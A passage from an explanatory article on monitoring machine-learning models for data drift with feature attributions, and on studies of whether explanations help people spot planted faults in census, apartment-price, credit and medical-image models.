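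In Ottawa, only 3.0% did. A model that gave Ottawa patients Calgary's average risk would predict more than four times the actual rate. Chunta and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to local referral habits and access to the procedure, and advise hospitals to recalibrate the model before using it. SHAP values for individual features would not reveal this problem.

### Comparing attributions between populations

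One set of attributions can't show whether a feature still works, but a change in attributions can be a warning. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 40,309 emergency visits in Southampton, England, to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. Its AUROC was 0.856 on visits after the training period but before the COVID-19 pandemic, and 0.826 on visits during the pandemic.

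Each week, the researchers calculated every feature's average share of the total attribution. Respiration rate, how the patient had arrived, and a detailed code for symptoms gained importance during the pandemic. The main complaint lost importance because the hospital's software had no category for COVID-19 yet, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific symptoms in the detailed code.

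These shifts began in March 2020, before the AUROC had fallen detectably. But respiration rate had also gained importance in December, perhaps because of flu, while the model's performance stayed stable. A change in attributions may therefore be a false alarm.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. A developer calculates attributions for held-out people from the training population and for people from the new one, then trains a logistic regression to predict from the attributions which population each person belongs to. If the regression's AUROC is about 0.5, the original model is using its features in the same way in both populations. If the AUROC is higher, the regression's weights point to the features responsible for the difference.

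The test ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use, because their attributions are always zero. It can also detect changes that leave the distribution of predictions the same. Suppose a model adds a score for age to a score for illness, and one hospital has young, very ill patients while another has old, mildly ill ones. The total scores could have the same distribution at both hospitals, but the attributions for age and illness would not. Any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that two people with different predictions must have at least one different attribution, because attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant.

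In another test, Mougan and colleagues changed only the correlation between two features, from 0 to 0.2. Checking each feature separately did not detect the change, but the attributions clearly differed. The model multiplied the two features, so the attribution of each depended on the other. In a linear model, the simple formula makes each attribution depend only on its own feature, so checking the attributions one at a time would have missed the change.

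Another test used a model trained on Californians in 2014 to predict who had a commute of more than 20 minutes, and compared its attributions for them with its attributions for people across the country in 2018. The attributions for California in 2018 were the most similar to those from 2014, and the attributions for Puerto Rico were the least similar. In Puerto Rico, the attribution to citizenship status differed most. This doesn't show that citizenship led to any wrong predictions, because the comparison didn't use people's actual commutes.

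A fixed model's attributions depend only on its inputs, so the test can't detect concept shift, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. Any other method that doesn't use outcomes has the same limit. Duckworth and colleagues say they can't formally detect concept shift, but they suggest treating a drop in performance while attributions stay stable as a sign of it. This is a reasonable clue, but weekly average attributions can stay the same while the mix of patients changes.

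In an earlier paper, *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) did use attributions to show concept shift. They created two populations with the same features but swapped the effects of two features on the outcome. They trained a separate model on each population, and the attributions differed even though the predictions had the same distribution. Training the second model requires outcomes from the new population, and someone who has those outcomes can compare the two models' weights directly, as Ji and colleagues did when they found that the weight for heart failure had changed sign.

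Two models can also differ even when they were trained on similar populations, because many models may fit the same data almost equally well. To account for this, *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) averages each feature's importance over all decision trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and over resampled versions of the data. It then looks for the people whose removal from one dataset would make its feature importances most like those of the other. An analyst can inspect those people's records for a pattern.

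### Dividing a drop in performance

Another approach starts with the total change and divides it among its possible causes. *ShapShift* (2026) does this for a model's average prediction. If the average rises, part of the rise might come from a larger share of older patients and part from low blood pressure becoming more common among them. This can explain why a hospital gets more high-risk scores, but it can't show whether the scores are wrong.

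Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, instead divide a drop in performance among parts of the data distribution, such as how common each age is or how blood pressure depends on age. They use the same averaging over orders as SHAP. To estimate the effect of changing only some parts, they reweight cases from the training population until those parts match the new population. This works only if the training data include the kinds of cases found in that population.

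The two invented hospitals illustrate how the division works. The model classifies patients with the flag as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. Hospitals A and B differ in how common the flag is and how much risk goes with it.

| What changes from A to B | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% |
| Only how common the flag is | 28% |
| Only the risk with and without the flag | 24% |
| Both | 50% |

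The error rises by 39 percentage points. Changing how common the flag is adds about 17 points if this change is applied first and 26 if it is applied second, an average of 22. The change in risk accounts for the remaining 17. More than half of the increase therefore counts as covariate shift, even though the flag has become useless. A feature can still be spurious when covariate shift accounts for a large share of the increase in error.

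The attribution also depends on how the analyst splits the distribution. An analyst could split it into the death rate and how often doctors order the test for patients who die and for patients who survive, instead of the flag and the risk that goes with it. Because the death rate is 10% at both hospitals, this split attributes all 39 points to the doctors' ordering habits. That result is more useful to a hospital because it shows what differs between the two places.

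Both splits describe the same data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear model and require the analyst to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. They also assume that the data include every relevant variable. If an unrecorded variable has changed, its effect will be attributed to something else.

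Researchers tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, was 0.0366 higher for the Southern patients, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this increase (29.5%) to age. After they added more older patients to the training data, the model did 10.8% better in the South, and the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients, with or without the original data.

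However, the researchers had created much of the age difference themselves by removing older patients from the Midwestern data, because earlier work had found little loss between these regions. The experiment shows that the method can find a known change and that fixing it helps. Most of the drop came from other parts of the distribution, and one of the larger ones was how vital signs depend on age and other demographic features. Nobody knows how much each of those parts really contributed, and the method's estimates depend on a causal graph that the researchers based partly on algorithms for finding causes in data. Such algorithms rarely found any causes on the TableShift tasks.

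## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a bad feature

Feature attribution exposed faults such as the hypertension model's use of blood pressure drugs only because someone recognised that the drugs didn't belong there. Published examples are mostly successes, since nobody writes about a bad feature they haven't noticed. To measure how often people miss a fault, researchers can plant one in the data, or choose a case that the model gets badly wrong, and count how many people notice.

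### Planted faults in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. (Caruana, who told the story of the asthma rule, is a co-author.) The team first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into census data or into the questions. Six participants used a GAM and its curves, and five used SHAP with gradient-boosted trees. All 11 had a tutorial and could explore the data.

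| Problem | What the team did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values replaced by the average | Changed age to 38 for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
| One category under several names | Split federal employees among three job categories | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns with the same information | Included education twice | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
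| Old data | Asked whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to guide improvements | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing a problem. The two problems that most people noticed depended least on the charts. One was that the data dated from 1994, which people can see is old without looking at a model. Participants noticed the other four problems in 11 of 44 possible cases, or 25%.

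The altered ages are the closest of these to a spurious correlation. Suppose 25 of 1,000 people are 38 years old and 10 of them have high incomes. If someone enters 38 for another 25 people, all with high incomes, the share of high earners at that age rises from 40% to 70%. A model trained on this table will overestimate the income of people who really are 38. It will still pass a held-out test, because the held-out rows contain the same altered ages.

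The model's predictions rose sharply at age 38, but several participants found reasons to accept this. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The agreement meant little, because the test used the same altered data as the model. Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

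Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or to rate the model as unready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

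Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on any of the three kinds of chart, and about half misunderstood it completely. People who used the GAM read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. GAM users were also more sceptical of the model when the names were rearranged, but the two groups worked with different models, so the explanation method may not be the only reason for these differences.

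People who had used machine learning for longer tended to rate the model as less ready. But one participant with two months of experience worried about the high predictions in the late thirties, and another with four years saw no red flags in the rearranged charts.

Neither part of the study included people who had no explanations, so the study shows that many people miss faults while using these tools, but not whether they would have missed more without them.

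### Apartment prices with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, compared people who could see a model's weights with people who couldn't. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used either two or eight features.

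The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to test whether people would notice this weakness. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the apartment's predicted price, making the prediction far too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the weight for bathrooms corrected the price less than those who couldn't, though one might expect them to correct it more. The result was the same when the researchers divided all the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new people, to check that New York's high prices hadn't confused the first group.

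The first two experiments also included people who had no model. Their estimates for ordinary apartments were worse than those of people with a model. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the people without a model did best, followed by those who saw only the model's predictions. People who also saw the model's weights did worst.

People who saw the formula for the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better by accepting its predictions.

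Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Two later results fit that explanation:

- In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who later saw the weights then corrected the unusual prices about as well as those who didn't.
- In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning led people to correct the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse.

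These participants were laypeople estimating one price at a time, which is a different task from deciding whether a model should use a feature. The researchers had done something closer to the second task when they designed the three-bathroom apartment. They had seen from the weights that the model would overvalue it, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The formula helped the researchers, who were looking for a weakness and had time to study it, but it hindered the participants, who only had to estimate a price.

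### Credit tools compared with one another

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools that lenders can buy or download. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) applied tools from seven companies and several open-source tools to models that predict credit card default. The researchers planted no faults, and because the credit records were real, nobody knew which features mattered most. They could therefore only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks, such as features chosen at random.

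American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Blattner and colleagues used the tools to pick four features to explain each of 3,000 rejections. For each one, they then looked for another applicant with very similar values for those features. If the features explain the rejection, the model should reject the second applicant too. In another test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and recalculated the predicted risk of default.

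The table shows averages for a logistic regression with 44 features and for two complex models, a neural network and a set of boosted trees, that could use more than 600 features.

| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants accepted: logistic regression | Similar applicants accepted: complex models | Change in predicted risk (points): logistic regression | Change in predicted risk (points): complex models |
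|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, features that raised the risk most | 9% | 4% | −7 | −4 |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | −12 | +1 |
| At random | 27% | 33% | +1 | 0 |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than random choice, while SHAP did much better. But on the logistic regression, LIME's features lowered the predicted risk more than SHAP's, perhaps because LIME approximates a model with a linear one. How a company used SHAP also mattered. Two tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign. With these tools, the complex models accepted 15% to 24% of the similar applicants, probably partly because the tools could list a feature that had lowered an applicant's risk as a reason for rejection.

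Even the better tools often gave different results. Two tools of the kind in the table's first row shared an average of 1.8 of their four features for the complex models and 2.4 for the logistic regression. For two LIME tools, the averages were 0.3 for the complex models and 1.1 for the logistic regression.

Much of the disagreement involved features that record nearly the same thing, such as mortgage payments that are 30, 60 or 90 days late. Blattner and colleagues also used the tools to list the ten most important features in each model as a whole. For the complex models, the lists from two SHAP tools typically had 2.7 of the ten features in common. That rose to 8 when the researchers grouped features by type of information. Some of the increase would occur by chance, because there are far fewer groups than features. Still, a lender can put more trust in a finding about late mortgage payments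 in general than in one about a single feature, such as payments 90 days late.

### Credit models in other years

Blattner and colleagues trained the models on applicants from 2012 and tested them on applicants from 2010 and 2015. AUROC fell by 0.017 for the simple models and 0.014 for the complex ones. The default rate was 1.7 percentage points higher in the new data, but average predicted risk rose by only 0.8 points in the simple models and 0.6 in the complex ones.

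The researchers also checked whether the tools could identify the features behind the fall in AUROC. For each tool's list of ten features, they resampled the 2012 applicants so that those features had the same distribution as in the new data, then measured how much of the fall this reproduced.

| How the ten features were chosen | Simple models | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4% | 9% |
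| LIME, or the smallest changes that would alter a prediction | 2% | 5% |
| Permutation importance | 20% | 18% |
| SHAP | 29% | 26% |
| Largest change in the feature's distribution | 36% | 36% |
| Largest change in importance between the two populations | 97% | 71% |

A SHAP list made from the 2012 data alone accounted for roughly a quarter of the fall. Checking which features had changed most, which doesn't require explaining the model, did somewhat better. Comparing importance in the two populations did best, but the match may be partly accidental, because resampling on those features changed the spread of the predictions about 9 to 12 times as much as it had really changed.

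Resampling reproduces only covariate shift. To include concept shift too, the researchers built a small stand-in model from each list of ten features and tested it on both populations. But even stand-ins built from ten random features reproduced 65% to 72% of the fall in AUROC, so this test can't clearly separate good lists from bad ones. The study didn't identify any feature whose relationship with default had changed.

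The companies also lacked some feature descriptions, because the credit bureau that supplied the data required the researchers to hide them. Even when a tool showed that a feature mattered, its users couldn't always judge whether the feature made sense.

A lender that finds an important feature may still not know how to repair the model. In another part of the study, some companies tried to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority applicants and others by dropping the few features that contributed most to it. This usually made predictions less accurate and didn't reliably narrow the gap. Methods that automatically searched through many alternative models did better.

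### Two studies with medical and animal images

Researchers can plant a shortcut and know exactly where it is more easily in images than in tabular data, though the results may not carry over to models trained on tables. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the added signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the associated class.

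They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, after warning some of them that the model might rely on a spurious signal. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the unwarned people detect the problem. Only one kind helped those who had been warned, and only when the signal was visible. That method measures how strongly the predictions depend on a concept the user names, such as stripes, so someone who doesn't suspect the stripes has no reason to test for them.

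In tests without human participants, feature attribution could find a visible signal that the researchers already knew about, but was less effective at finding the blurred background. It could also wrongly indicate that a model relied on a signal. A developer who acted on this error might remove a harmless feature.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal spurious correlations in neural networks even when nobody knows about them beforehand. It proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation do this.

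Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested image explanations on clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each viewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without explanations.

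Ordinary AI predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians knew enough medicine to recognise that bone density can't diagnose pneumonia. But their task was to diagnose patients, not to inspect a model, and with only nine cases each they had little chance to notice a repeated error.

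### Why the asthma rule stood out

The people who found the asthma rule had several advantages. They were preparing for a clinical trial, so they had a reason to look for danger before any patient was at risk. The rule was also short, named a condition every doctor knows, and contradicted what doctors know about it. An unexpectedly high income at age 38 is odd, but it doesn't contradict anything a data scientist knows about income, and people can easily invent a reason for it.

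The asthma case also can't be used to estimate how often such readers succeed, because nobody planted a known number of faults in the pneumonia data. The pneumonia team's experience doesn't show that doctors will do as well at catching a similar fault while treating patients.

People seem to do better when they already suspect a problem. The warning about bathrooms improved their estimates, and the hint about spurious signals made one type of explanation useful. But the hint didn't make the other two types useful, so the explanation also has to suit what people suspect.

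The evidence on expertise is more mixed. Experienced data scientists were more cautious about the census model, but clinicians failed to correct for biased predictions in their own field. To catch a bad feature, people seem to need knowledge of both the subject and the explanation method, and enough time to use it. None of these studies varied all three factors separately.

Having fewer features probably helps too. People were best at predicting the output of the two-feature apartment formula, and in the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating prices. Credit tools also agreed more often about the model with 44 features. But a short list doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. The census data had far fewer features than the complex credit models, and most participants still missed the altered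 ages.

None of the four studies with human participants provided data from a second population, so they can't show how much such data would help. It would make some faults much easier to see. In the invented census example, 70% of people recorded as 38 have high incomes. If a second table with correct ages showed 40%, an analyst could spot the discrepancy without judging whether 70% was plausible. A second table wouldn't help if it came from an office that filled in missing ages in the same way.

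### Explanations as one check among several

Several of these researchers still defend explanations, but not as a complete safeguard. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that a visible formula can help developers find weaknesses and let officials check that a model doesn't use a forbidden feature. They suggest hiding the formula from everyday users until those users ask for it, warning them about unusual cases, and having them make their own estimate first.

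Kaur and colleagues found that the charts sometimes helped people uncover problems. They want tools that encourage slower reasoning and let users ask follow-up questions. One participant said it was hard to evaluate what a tool showed without starting from a hypothesis. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise developers who suspect that an image model relies on a visible signal to check by examining explanations for images that contain it.

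Blattner and colleagues regard explanations as a complement to building a model for a specific goal, such as fairer approvals. They also expect benefits from explaining groups of related features instead of individual ones. Jabbour wants better ways to tell clinicians why a model made its prediction.

These arguments are strongest when someone already has a particular feature in mind. An explanation that raises no concern is only weak evidence that a model is sound. Seven of the 11 data scientists raised no concern about the altered ages, even though the researchers had asked them specifically about age and income.
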